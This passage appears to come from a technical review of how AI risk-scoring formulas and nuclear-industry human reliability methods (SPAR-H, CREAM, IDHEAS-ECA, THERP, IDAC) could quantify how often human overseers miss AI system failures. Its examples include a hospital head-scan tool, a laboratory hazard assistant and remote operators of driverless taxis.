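Another approach is to ask for fewer judgements. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that people tend to underestimate risks when they rate them by impression, partly from optimism and partly because they face deadlines and a high rating may delay a product. They propose a list of 64 factors that an organisation can observe and document.

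Before putting a number on how likely a biased output is, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and whether similar incidents have happened before. Different departments can handle the parts they know best, with security staff looking at the system's defences, data scientists at the model and lawyers at the regulations. An auditor can later check the evidence behind each answer more easily than a team's opinion of its own ethics.

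The factors feed into ratings of likelihood and impact. Each rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for every relevant factor, up to 5. In the paper's example, a system that handles very sensitive and very valuable data for a large number of users gets 1 + 3 = 4 for impact. The final score is:

**risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)**

Control effectiveness is another rating from 1 to 5. It covers every safeguard, so human oversight would presumably count towards it.

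Counting factors gives them equal weight, and the result depends on how the list divides them. If "very sensitive" and "very valuable" describe the same medical records, the system gets two points for one problem. Removing the duplicate would lower the impact from 4 to 3 and the final score by a quarter. Murphy and Matthews respond that small overlaps hardly affect an additive score and that a complete list matters more than one with no overlaps. But one extra point is a lot on a five-point scale. They describe the count as a rule of thumb that assessors can adjust, but each adjustment brings back some of the judgement that the list was supposed to replace.

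Control effectiveness affects the result more than any single factor. With the highest likelihood and impact, a control rating of 1 gives a risk of 25 × 0.8 = 20, a rating of 4 gives 5, and a rating of 5 gives zero. An assessor who believes that the controls are excellent can therefore reduce any risk score to zero. The 64 factors describe only likelihood and impact, so the assessor has to judge control effectiveness without them. Optimism about one's own colleagues could distort the score most in this rating.

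The formula has one advantage over AI_TAF's. The expression in brackets works like a miss probability, because it is the share of the risk that remains after the controls are applied. An organisation that measured how many failures its overseers catch could use that figure instead of the rating. Murphy and Matthews say their framework still needs testing in real organisations, including to see whether it reduces incidents.

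### Adding governance to a composite score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate score in *CORTEX*. They sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, into 29 groups, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. Each group has a likelihood rating, based on how frequent its incidents are, and an impact rating, based on how serious they are. A formula converts the product of the two ratings into a severity between 0 and 1.

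The composite score is a weighted sum of this severity and five modifiers, which also range from 0 to 1:

**score = 0.35 × severity + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical exposure + 0.10 × environment + 0.15 × residual risk**

Context is how sensitive the area of use is, and environment is how widely the public can reach the system. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. It is higher when a system lacks human oversight, logs or a fallback, so overseers affect the score mainly through residual risk.

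For a general-purpose chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set the five modifiers between 0.60 and 0.75. Together the modifiers add 0.4375 to the score of every group of failures, so the two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438. Discriminatory outcomes, which have the highest possible likelihood and impact, score 0.770. No failure of this chatbot can therefore be in the Critical tier (0.85 and above) or the Minimal tier (below 0.30).

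The modifiers are the same for all 29 groups, so they do not affect the ranking of the groups, which depends only on likelihood multiplied by impact. The modifiers matter only when an analyst compares one system with another, such as the chatbot with a diagnostic tool in a hospital.

One of the two groups with zero likelihood covers interfaces that lead people to trust an AI system too much, a cause of automation bias. It contains only two recorded incidents. Failures to pass a decision to a human reviewer also rank near the bottom, with ten incidents. These problems may be rare, or people who report incidents may describe the wrong output and leave out the person who accepted it. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge underreporting in incident databases.

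A more basic problem is that the governance modifier gives organisations with better governance a higher risk score. An organisation with documented processes might get a modifier of 0.80, while one with externally audited processes might get 0.95. All else being equal, the second organisation's risk score is 0.0225 higher. In AI_TAF, by contrast, a more mature team can only lower the risk. The governance modifier is also higher for systems that face strict regulation, which makes sense because the law is strict where failures are most serious.

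Muhammad and colleagues' account of residual risk is similarly confused. In discussing missing audit trails, they report that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03, but by their formula the score should fall by 0.0075.

### What simulation adds

Muhammad and colleagues also run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times and records how the result varies. They argue that a single fixed score gives a misleading impression of stability and that a simulation can reveal risks that might turn out much worse than expected.

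The simulation covered ten groups of failures, with 1,000 draws for each. Likelihood and impact varied by up to 10% from their original values, and the modifiers varied around theirs with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. For discriminatory outcomes, the median score was 0.769 and 90% of the scores were below 0.783. In each of the ten groups, the standard deviation of the score was between 0.011 and 0.015.

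The apparent precision of these results comes mostly from the assumptions. The spread the researchers chose for the five modifiers is enough by itself to give the score a standard deviation of about 0.010, which can be calculated from the weights without a simulation. If they had assumed twice as much uncertainty about the modifiers, that part of the score's standard deviation would have doubled, and the simulation provides no evidence about which assumption is right.

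A simulation is more useful when its inputs come from data. If a hospital knew from testing that its radiologists miss between 5% and 20% of the head-scan tool's errors, a simulation could show how that uncertainty combines with uncertainty about the tool's error rate. The result would still depend on the formula being right. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully carry through the uncertainty from subjective modifier values. The simulation also keeps the weights fixed, although nobody knows what they should be.

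### How much depends on the weights

Muhammad and colleagues give severity the largest weight because they say it should matter most, and they weight governance and residual risk above technical exposure because of regulation and the danger of failed controls. They don't explain why governance gets 0.15 rather than 0.10 or 0.25. They say organisations may set their own weights by expert judgement or other methods, and they leave alternatives for particular industries to future work.

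Suppose an organisation moves 0.10 of the weight from severity to governance, so that both have 0.25. The score for discriminatory outcomes falls from 0.770 to 0.750. The score for the two groups with zero likelihood rises from 0.4375 to 0.5125, which moves them from the Low tier to Moderate. This 0.075 increase is more than six times the standard deviation that the simulation found for them, so the choice of weights, which the simulation leaves out, is a much larger source of uncertainty than the ones it includes.

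The three designs differ greatly in how far good overseers can reduce a risk, which is the weight that matters most for human oversight. The table shows a serious risk with the worst and best possible ratings for the part of each formula that includes overseers. In the second and third rows, that part also covers technical safeguards.

| Design | Serious risk used as an example | Worst rating | Best rating |
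|---|---|---|---|
| AI_TAF | Index of 60, a High risk | Very High | Medium |
| Murphy and Matthews | Likelihood 5, impact 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Discriminatory outcomes from a chatbot | 0.83 (High) | 0.68 (Moderate) |

Murphy and Matthews' formula multiplies risk by a factor for controls, so perfect controls remove the risk completely. The composite score treats controls as one term in a sum, so they can lower the score by at most 0.15, however serious the failure they prevent. Both results follow from the form of the equations and are not findings about overseers. Multiplication is the better choice for a team that reliably catches failures, because a caught failure does little or no harm, however bad it would otherwise have been.

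Choosing the size of the multiplier would require data on how many failures high-rated and low-rated teams catch, and none of the three designs has such data. Until it exists, an analyst can report the team's scores next to the risk rating without combining them, much as Seralidou and colleagues recommend for threat, vulnerability and impact. A manager could then see that the chatbot has no defence against manipulated inputs and that its administrator is good at her job, and would have no reason to postpone the defences because she is.

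## How human reliability analysis turns working conditions into an error probability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of engineering methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a defined task. Nuclear engineers developed many of these methods because a reactor's safety depends on its operators as well as its pumps and valves. HRA produces a probability, which an analyst can use as all or part of the miss probability, whereas a maturity score can only move a risk level up or down.

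The calculation usually has five steps:

1. Define the task and what counts as failing at it.
2. Choose a base human error probability for that type of task.
3. Multiply it by performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as training or time pressure.
4. Correct for dependence, because one person's failure can make the next person's more likely.
5. Enter the result in an event tree, a diagram that follows an accident through each point at which somebody or something could have stopped it.

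The task has to be defined narrowly, because one as vague as "oversee the head-scan tool" can't be given an error probability. "Notice, before signing the report, that the tool has missed a visible bleed" is specific enough, since an investigator could look at the scan and the report and decide whether the radiologist failed.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, describe HRA as a core part of risk assessment in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They also warn that good data are scarce and that analysts still rely on expert judgement. Both problems affect the base values and the multipliers, so the results are less precise than they look.

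### The SPAR-H calculation

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler methods. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) wrote its manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*. The NRC later added step-by-step guidance for analysts who have detailed information about a particular plant.

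SPAR-H divides work into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis is working out what is happening and what to do about it, and its base error probability is 0.01. Action is carrying out the decision, and its base error probability is 0.001. If a task involves both, the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them.

The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. An ordinary, satisfactory condition has a multiplier of 1, a bad condition has a higher one, and some good conditions have a lower one:

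**human error probability = base value × product of the eight multipliers**

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis | Multipliers for action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | 0.01 to 10 |
| Stress | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Ergonomics, including displays | 0.5 to 50 | 0.5 to 50 |
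| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | 0.5 to 5 |

If there isn't enough time to do the task, or the person is unfit to do it, the error probability is 1, whatever the multiplication gives.

Three of the factors describe the team and its organisation most directly. Training counts as low when people have less than about six months of experience or instruction. Ratings for procedures range from missing or incomplete to good. Work processes cover planning, communication, supervision, management support and safety culture, so teamwork falls mostly under this factor. Work processes are poor when, for example, nobody mentions at a shift handover that a piece of equipment is under repair.

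### A weak and a strong review team

Suppose the task is to notice an error in an AI system's output. This is diagnosis, so the base error probability is 0.01. One team has little training and poor work processes, while another is highly trained and works together well. All other conditions are ordinary.

**weak team: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2**

**strong team: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004**

The weak team misses one error in 5 and the strong team one in 250, a 50-fold difference. Training accounts for a factor of 20 and work processes for a factor of 2.5.

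Correcting the output is an action, so with the action multipliers, the weak team's chance of failing to correct it is 0.001 × 3 × 5 = 0.015, and the strong team's is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025. The total risk is 0.215 for the weak team and 0.00425 for the strong team, and nearly all of it comes from not noticing.

That is reasonable for a reactor operator, who is expected to act and mainly has to avoid turning the wrong valve, but less so for an overseer who is afraid to overrule a machine. One team in the opening section stopped only two-thirds of the failures it noticed, so its true probability of failing to act was one in three. The nearest factor in SPAR-H is work processes, and rating them as poor gives this team a probability of 0.005.

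Ethics has no factor of its own either. Safety culture is part of work processes, but none of the eight factors concerns what an overseer wants to achieve. The racist admissions overseer that Sterz and colleagues imagine could be experienced, rested and well equipped, and would then get a very low error probability.

The base value of 0.01 is also a problem because it was not derived from people reviewing AI output, and a faint bleed on a scan may be much harder to notice than an alarm in a control room. An analyst could allow for this by rating the task as highly complex, with a multiplier of 5. The strong team's miss probability would then rise to 0.02, and the weak team's to 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 1, which would mean the weak team never catches anything.

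SPAR-H has a correction for such cases. When three or more factors are worse than ordinary, the analyst uses this formula, in which M is the product of all eight multipliers:

**corrected probability = (base × M) / (base × (M − 1) + 1)**

For the weak team, M is 100, so the corrected probability is 1 / (0.99 + 1), or about 0.50. The correction keeps the result below 1 however many working conditions are poor. It also reduces the ratio between the teams' error probabilities from 50 to 25.

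Because the correction applies only when at least three factors are bad, adding a bad factor can lower the calculated error probability. A team with no procedures and poor work processes has two bad factors and an uncorrected probability of 0.01 × 50 × 2 = 1. If the team is also under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67. The drop comes from the correction, not from any benefit of stress. An analyst who compares teams near the threshold should calculate the probabilities with and without the correction before concluding that one team is safer.

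### Why procedures outweigh teamwork

For diagnosis, the multiplier for procedures differs by a factor of 100 between the worst and best ratings, compared with 20 for training and 2.5 for work processes. A manager who took these figures literally would improve procedures well before communication.

The gap is smaller for ordinary workplaces, since few have no procedures at all. Procedures that exist but are poor have a multiplier of 5 for diagnosis, against 2 for poor work processes. The balance also changes for action, where poor work processes have a multiplier of 5 and low training has 3. In SPAR-H, bad teamwork therefore multiplies the error probability by more when people carry out a decision than when they work out what is wrong.

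Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, found that the manual, which Blackman helped to write, does not explain clearly where the multipliers came from. They traced many to an older method, THERP, and the others to expert judgement. The low multiplier for work processes is therefore partly an opinion about nuclear plants, not a measurement of how much teamwork matters in general.

*Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) gives teamwork a larger role, citing findings that poor communication and coordination contribute more to accidents than a lack of technical knowledge does. This doesn't necessarily contradict SPAR-H, because the share of accidents that involve poor communication depends on how common it is as well as how much harm it does each time. If every plant has decent procedures and many have poor communication, poor communication will appear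 in more accident reports than poor procedures will, even if its multiplier is smaller.

Procedures deserve more weight in a control room than in AI oversight because engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail. This lets them write procedures that start from symptoms, the kind to which SPAR-H gives its best rating. If the pressure falls below a certain level, for example, the crew takes certain steps to keep the reactor safe, whether or not it knows the cause.

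A hospital could adopt a similar rule for its head-scan tool. If radiologists overrule the tool twice as often this week as last week, the duty manager suspends it until somebody finds out why. The rule works for failures that nobody predicted, but only if radiologists notice the errors and overrule the tool.

### How CREAM and IDHEAS-ECA treat teams

Teamwork weighs much more in CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, which Hollnagel published in 1998. The analyst rates nine working conditions, including training, procedures, available time and the quality of crew collaboration. In the basic version, the analyst counts how many conditions improve performance and how many reduce it. The counts determine how much control the crew has over its work, and each degree of control has a range of error probabilities:

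| Degree of control | Range of error probability |
|---|---|
| Strategic: the crew plans ahead | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical: the crew follows known procedures | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic: the crew reacts to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled: the crew acts almost at random | 0.1 to 1 |

Each condition counts once, so deficient collaboration worsens the estimate as much as inappropriate procedures do. Collaboration has four levels. "Very efficient" improves performance, "deficient" reduces it, and "efficient" and "inefficient" have no significant effect. Raising a hospital team from inefficient to efficient would therefore not change the estimate.

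In the extended version of Hollnagel's CREAM, very efficient collaboration halves the error probability and deficient collaboration doubles it. That is a fourfold difference, compared with a 2.5-fold difference for diagnosis in SPAR-H. The two methods differ more on procedures than on teamwork. The basic version of CREAM is too coarse to compare two similar teams, because its probability ranges overlap and most of them span a factor of 50 or more.

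Neither method has a separate calculation for a failure between teams. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, does. It divides a human action into critical tasks, meaning those that must succeed for the whole action to succeed. Each critical task can fail in up to five ways:

- detection: people don't notice a cue;
- understanding: they notice it but misjudge the situation;
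- decision-making: they understand the situation but choose the wrong response;
- execution: they carry out the response badly;
- coordination between teams: each group may do its own part well, but the parts don't fit together.

Twenty factors affect these failures, including staffing, training, procedures, "teamwork and organizational factors" and work processes. IDHEAS-ECA separates the last two, which SPAR-H mostly treats as one. Only three factors set the base error probability: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and how good the available information is. The rest, including teamwork, are weights that adjust the base.

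The analyst also estimates the chance that the work will take longer than the time available. If P꜀ is the combined probability of the five kinds of failure across all critical tasks and Pₜ is the probability of running out of time, then:

**overall error probability = 1 − (1 − P꜀) × (1 − Pₜ)**

Suppose the hospital needs to suspend its head-scan tool after an update makes it unreliable. Radiologists have to notice the change, clinical safety staff have to recognise it as a fault in the tool, and the IT department has to turn the tool off without disrupting other scanning. As an illustration, let the chance of failure be 0.02 for detection, 0.03 for understanding, 0.10 for coordination between the departments and 0.05 for running out of time. P꜀ is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90), or about 0.14, and the overall probability of failure, which includes running out of time, is about 0.19. With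 perfect coordination, the overall probability would be about 0.10.

In IDHEAS-ECA, coordination is a separate way to fail, so excellent radiologists can't make up for poor coordination. Even if detection and understanding never failed, the overall error probability would still be about 0.15. In SPAR-H, poor work processes multiply the error probability produced by the other factors, so their effect shrinks as the individuals get better. IDHEAS-ECA better describes cross-functional collaboration when one department knows about a problem and another has the off switch.

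The NRC drew the base values and weights from a database of human error data, and describes the method as suitable for any engineering system in which people have a role. An analyst applying it to AI oversight would still have to decide how well the data fit that work. A related NRC method, designed for reactors that are generating power, assumes that crews have trained together within fixed team structures. Radiologists, hospital IT staff and a software vendor usually haven't trained together, and may have no agreed team structure.

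### When one miss makes another more likely

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% (10% × 10%) only if they are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the probability that the other will miss the same error.

Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out the standard correction for dependence between checkers in the handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. They distinguish five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that a later checker misses an error that an earlier checker has missed. In these formulas, P is the probability that the later checker, working alone, misses an error.

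*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives a laboratory example that shows how much the level matters. A researcher working alone identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant identifies 70%, so their miss probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The last column shows the researcher's 0.2 multiplied by the AI assistant's chance of missing the same hazard.

| Dependence | Formula | AI assistant's chance of missing a hazard that the researcher missed | Both miss |
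|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 0.335 | 0.067 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The AI assistant reduces missed hazards from 20% to 6% with zero dependence, to 13% with high dependence, and not at all with complete dependence.

Radpour uses the 6% figure to criticise a benchmark whose designers judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models scored below 70%. Radpour argues that an assistant that finds only 70% of hazards can still be valuable as a second check on a fallible person. This argument is correct but limited, and it is a good reason not to judge a checker by its accuracy alone.

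The size of the benefit is much less certain, because all of the paper's numerical examples assume that the AI adviser's errors are independent of the human's. Radpour argues that the adviser's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, since software doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. But people also miss some hazards because they are hard to see, and the adviser may miss those too.

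Suppose half the hazards are easy and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the AI assistant misses 10% and 50%. Their averages are still 20% and 30%. If their misses are independent within each kind, they both miss 0.5% of the easy hazards and 17.5% of the hard ones, which averages 9%. This is one and a half times the 6% found by multiplying their averages, although neither has influenced the other.

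People also respond when the assistant flags nothing. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI output, and calls this the most dangerous situation. In another of the paper's examples, a tired researcher on the night shift misses half the hazards, and the same AI assistant cuts the misses to 15%. But tired people may be especially likely to take the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well. With high dependence between their errors, the researcher and the assistant together would miss 0.5 × 0.65, or about 33%, of the hazards.

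The result also depends on who checks first. The table starts with the researcher's miss probability of 0.2 and multiplies it by the chance that the AI assistant misses the same hazard. If the AI assistant checks first and the researcher relies on its answer, the calculation starts with the AI assistant's 0.3 instead. High dependence then gives 0.3 × (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.18, and complete dependence gives 0.30. Automation bias can therefore make the pair perform worse than the researcher alone, because a researcher who always accepts the AI assistant's answer misses 30% of hazards instead of 20%.

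A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The researcher misses 20 of every 100 hazards and, with zero dependence, the assistant finds 14 of those 20, so the overall miss probability is 0.06. If the researcher ignores a third of those warnings, between 4 and 5 of the 14 hazards go unaddressed, and the probability rises to about 0.11.

### Why colleagues make the same mistakes

In SPAR-H, an analyst chooses the level of dependence between two tasks by asking whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether any new cues appear in between. The idea is that a person who has misunderstood a situation will probably keep misunderstanding it until something changes.

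These questions fit a control room better than a network of AI overseers. Two radiologists in different cities, reading scans in different months, would look nearly independent. They could still share several causes of error:

- Training. If both took the same vendor's course, and the course never mentioned that the tool performs badly on images from older scanners, neither will know to be careful with those images.
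- Tools. If both see the scan with the tool's highlighting already on it, both are likely to look hardest at the highlighted regions and may overlook the same bleed elsewhere.
- Incentives. If both hospitals pay by the number of scans reported, both radiologists have a reason to hurry through images that the tool has marked as normal.

Shared incentives can also stop people from reporting a problem they have noticed. If everyone on a team expects trouble for delaying a product, a second reviewer who sees the fault may keep quiet for the same reason as the first. Even a highly skilled reviewer would then add little if they had the same manager and bonus.

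Under the THERP formulas, the chance that a later checker repeats a miss is at least 1/7 (about 14%) at moderate dependence and at least 50% at high dependence, even if that checker would never miss anything alone. At moderate dependence, a second reviewer from the weak team in the worked example, with a miss probability of 0.2, repeats 31% of a colleague's misses. A reviewer from the strong team, with a miss probability of 0.004, repeats 15%. Reducing the reviewer's own miss probability fiftyfold therefore only about halves the share of misses repeated.

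Swain and Guttmann's formulas are rules of thumb, so the exact limits of 14% and 50% shouldn't be taken as facts about people. Experiments on second reviewers are better evidence of how much a second check adds. But the general point is sound. Once reviewers are competent, making them more independent may prevent more misses than training them further.

Frequent discussion helps colleagues learn from each other, which lowers each person's chance of missing an error. But they also pick up each other's assumptions, which raises the dependence between them. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record their own judgements before seeing each other's or the AI system's, then discuss the differences. Including reviewers from different professions may also help, since a security engineer and a doctor are unlikely to have learned the same mistaken assumptions.

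Long chains of checkers are especially easy to overrate. Under SPAR-H's rules, dependence must be at least moderate for the third error in a sequence and at least high for the fourth. Suppose four people check the same output and each would miss 10% of errors alone. If they were independent, all four would miss one error in 10,000. With low dependence for the second checker, moderate for the third and high for the fourth, all four would miss about 18 in 10,000. The last two checkers might also pay less attention because two people have already approved the output, which is the diffusion of responsibility that Gaube and colleagues describe.

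### Entering the result in an event tree

Once the analyst has an error probability for each person, they arrange the probabilities in order in an event tree. Event trees are the main tool of probabilistic risk assessment, which models chains of events and gives each step a probability. The tree begins with an initial failure, such as a wrong AI output. It branches where the first reviewer catches or misses the error, and the branch for a miss divides again at the next check. The probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it.

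These results show how many failures per million outputs get past every check for each of the two teams in the worked example, assuming the AI system fails on 2% of outputs. The second reviewer is always from the same team as the first and has the same miss probability.

| Checks | Weak team: failures let through | Strong team: failures let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4,000 | 80 |
| Two reviewers, zero dependence | 800 | 0.3 |
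| Two reviewers, moderate dependence | 1,257 | 12 |
| Two reviewers, high dependence | 2,400 | 40 |

An analyst who assumes the checks are independent when their dependence is moderate underestimates misses by a factor of about 1.6 for the weak team and about 37 for the strong team. Very low estimates for excellent teams therefore deserve the most suspicion, because they usually come from multiplying several small numbers. Accounting for dependence answers part of Kroll and colleagues' objection to multiplying the failure probabilities of components, but only if the analyst has a good idea of how dependent the checks are.

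An event tree can also account for the organisation people work in. In *The Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM)*, Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) trace how a nuclear plant plans, carries out and checks a type of work, such as maintenance. They rate organisational factors that affect the work, including communication and training. They then use the ratings to adjust the probability that several pieces of equipment fail in the same accident, because one badly run maintenance department may have left faults in all of them.

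For example, suppose a plant has two safety pumps, each out of order 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, both pumps are out of order 0.01% of the time. But if poor planning means that one pump is out of order 10% of the time that the other is, both are out of order 0.1% of the time, ten times as often. Each pump is still out of order only 1% of the time, so inspecting either one alone would reveal nothing unusual.

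Poor management of AI oversight could work in the same way. A hospital that is slow to test updates to its head-scan tool may also be slow to review radiologists' corrections and to fill gaps in the on-call rota. The tool is then most likely to get worse in the hospitals where people are least likely to notice. An event tree that gives each failure its own average probability will underestimate how often these failures happen together.

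## Team models in risk assessments of AI systems

One of the fullest attempts to include team factors in a risk model of an AI system concerns driverless taxis. Remote operators watch a fleet of these cars from a control room and help when a car can't handle a situation. Their job resembles that of nuclear reactor operators, so researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) started from a model of nuclear crews. More general risk models of AI include human oversight but describe the people who do it in much less detail.

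### A model of a control room crew

The nuclear model is IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context). *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response* (Chang and Mosleh, 2007) describes it as a way to predict how a control room crew will respond to an accident, for use in probabilistic risk assessment. Each simulated operator takes in information, decides what is wrong and what to do, and acts. Performance shaping factors such as stress and training affect all three stages. The crew has a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant, but most of the detail in the original model concerns individuals.

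*Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems* (Azarkhil, 2013) extended IDAC to the whole crew. Operators in the extended model pool information, agree on a decision and divide the work. Azarkhil, Mosleh and Ramos published a later version in 2025 as Team-centered IDAC.

The extension also models how a crew recovers from its members' errors. Someone has to detect the error, tell the others, and make sure it gets corrected. Azarkhil took these steps from Sasou and Reason, who reviewed accidents in nuclear power, aviation and shipping. They found that errors probably persisted because of poor communication, badly managed tasks, too much deference to authority, and too much professional courtesy.

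The three steps give a more detailed version of the miss probability, if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

**miss probability = 1 − (chance of detecting × chance of telling others × chance of correcting)**

Suppose a team detects 95% of failures, reports 70% of those it detects, and corrects 95% of those it reports. Its probability of missing a failure is 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.37. If it reported 95% of the failures it detected, that probability would be about 0.14. Reporting fails, for example, when a junior radiologist sees that the head-scan tool is missing bleeds but says nothing because they don't want to contradict a consultant who likes it.

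Azarkhil's list of factors also comes closer to ethics than SPAR-H's. It includes an operator's motivation, commitment to the role and concern for safety. These affect how well operators make decisions and detect, report and correct errors, but not how well they carry out an action. The factors for the whole team include mutual trust, shared goals, experience of working together and how evenly authority is spread.

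Two factors change during a simulated accident. Information load rises with the number of active alarms. It is low when 2 of the 8 alarms are on and high when more than 6 are. Time load rises as the crew runs out of time.

To turn the factors into probabilities, Azarkhil used the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM). Experts give each factor a weight for its importance and a rating for its condition:

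**success likelihood index = sum of (weight × rating) for all factors**

The analyst then converts the index into an error probability by comparing it with reference tasks. Suppose experts rate a crew's supervision 8 out of 10, its training 6 and its communication 3, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The index is 4 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 6.4. One reference task has an index of 2 and an error probability of 0.1, and another has an index of 8 and an error probability of 0.001. In the standard version of SLIM, the logarithm of the error probability falls linearly as the index rises, so this crew's error probability is about 0.003.

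If the experts swap the weights for supervision and communication, the index falls to 4.9 and the error probability more than triples, to about 0.011, even though the crew has not changed.

The team version of IDAC produces probabilities, but they depend heavily on expert judgement. Azarkhil simulated crews with different characteristics running a simplified steam plant and compared the results with theories and earlier studies of teams. Such a simulation only works out what its assumptions imply, so it can't show how often real operators speak up.

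### From reactor crews to remote operators

The 2025 study of remote operators by Correa-Jullian and colleagues covers Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under the conditions they were designed for. An operator may identify an object for the car or mark a route around an obstacle. Operators are supposed to help mainly when safety isn't at stake, but in real traffic it may be unclear whether it is, or there may be no time to decide. Operators also depend entirely on information from the control room's screens and speakers, which may be delayed or incomplete.

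The study treats the operator and the car as a human-autonomy team, in which people and at least one autonomous machine work towards a shared goal. It applies four groups of factors to both members:

| Factors | Remote operator | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and system | Number of cars per operator, training, procedures | Design, testing, software updates |
| Agent | Attention, fatigue, experience, tolerance of risk | Use of computing power, state of the sensors, range of testing, safety margins |
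| Situation | Delayed video, time pressure, stress, sense of responsibility | Weather, traffic, road layout, processing load |
| Team | Understanding of roles, trust in the car, leadership | Quality of its communication with the operator |

Using similar factors for both members helps an analyst follow a failure from one to the other. For example, a dirty sensor may delay an alarm and leave a tired operator too little time to respond. However, Correa-Jullian and colleagues accept that cohesion and awareness of roles apply mainly to people.

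The organisational factors also raise the problem of collaboration between departments, or even companies. One company may run the fleet, another may develop the driving software and a third may build the cars. A software update can make the operators' procedures out of date. If the developer doesn't tell the fleet company in time, operators may follow the old procedure correctly and still respond wrongly.

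The number of cars per operator matters because all the cars may need help at the same time. Suppose an operator supervises 20 cars and each needs help 1% of the time. If those times are independent, two or more cars will need help at once less than 2% of the time. But cars that run the same software can all fail together after a bad update, and a flooded district can stop many of them at once. Average workload doesn't show these times, when the operator is most likely to miss something.

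Correa-Jullian and colleagues name these factors but give no weights or probabilities for them. They say validation remains a challenge because little data has been collected on remote supervision. *Automated Vehicle Safety*, a 2026 report on automated trucks by Correa Jullian, Cohen D'Agostino and colleagues, instead derives measures for tracking safety that cover both safety drivers and remote operators.

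In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, an earlier paper about drivers inside automated cars, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) also list individual, situation and team factors and call for data to quantify error probabilities. They expect the human side to be easier to measure, because researchers can observe how quickly drivers respond and how well they take over.

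They also leave open who has the authority to correct whom, which a risk model has to specify. A driver should normally be able to overrule the car, but a drunk or sleepy driver may be the one making the error, and a car that is never allowed to overrule its driver can't recover from the driver's mistakes.

### What the driving experiment measured

In the UCLA dissertation *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, Correa-Jullian applied the approach to driver assistance, to cars that hand control back to a driver, and to remote operators. The experiment concerned the second case and used Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a driver ready to take over.

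*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probabilistic safety assessment conference PSAM 18, describes the design of a driving simulator experiment. Volunteers sat in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens while the car drove itself behind another vehicle at 56–61 km/h. At a random time between the second and fourth minutes, the car started to follow too closely. A message telling the driver to brake either appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away or didn't appear.

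Each volunteer drove four times, with and without the warning in both light and heavy traffic. The order varied from person to person. Drivers could take control whenever they liked, although the researchers told them that automated driving was preferred.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a UC Davis project summary, reports a collision probability of 6% with warnings and up to 52% without them. Over 70% of participants reported high mental demand when taking over. Heavy traffic increased participants' workload and made their steering less steady, which often outweighed the benefit of a warning.

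These collision figures are close to a measured miss probability, because a collision means the driver did not deal with the car's failure in time. But they show the effect of a warning, which is a technical factor. The team was one person and a car, so an analyst can't learn from the experiment what happens when an operator disagrees with a colleague or defers to a supervisor.

The figures may also differ from those on a real road. Drivers who faced a failure on every trip had good reason to expect another, whereas a commuter might see none for months and stop watching. On the other hand, a crash in a simulator does no harm, so some volunteers may have taken less care.

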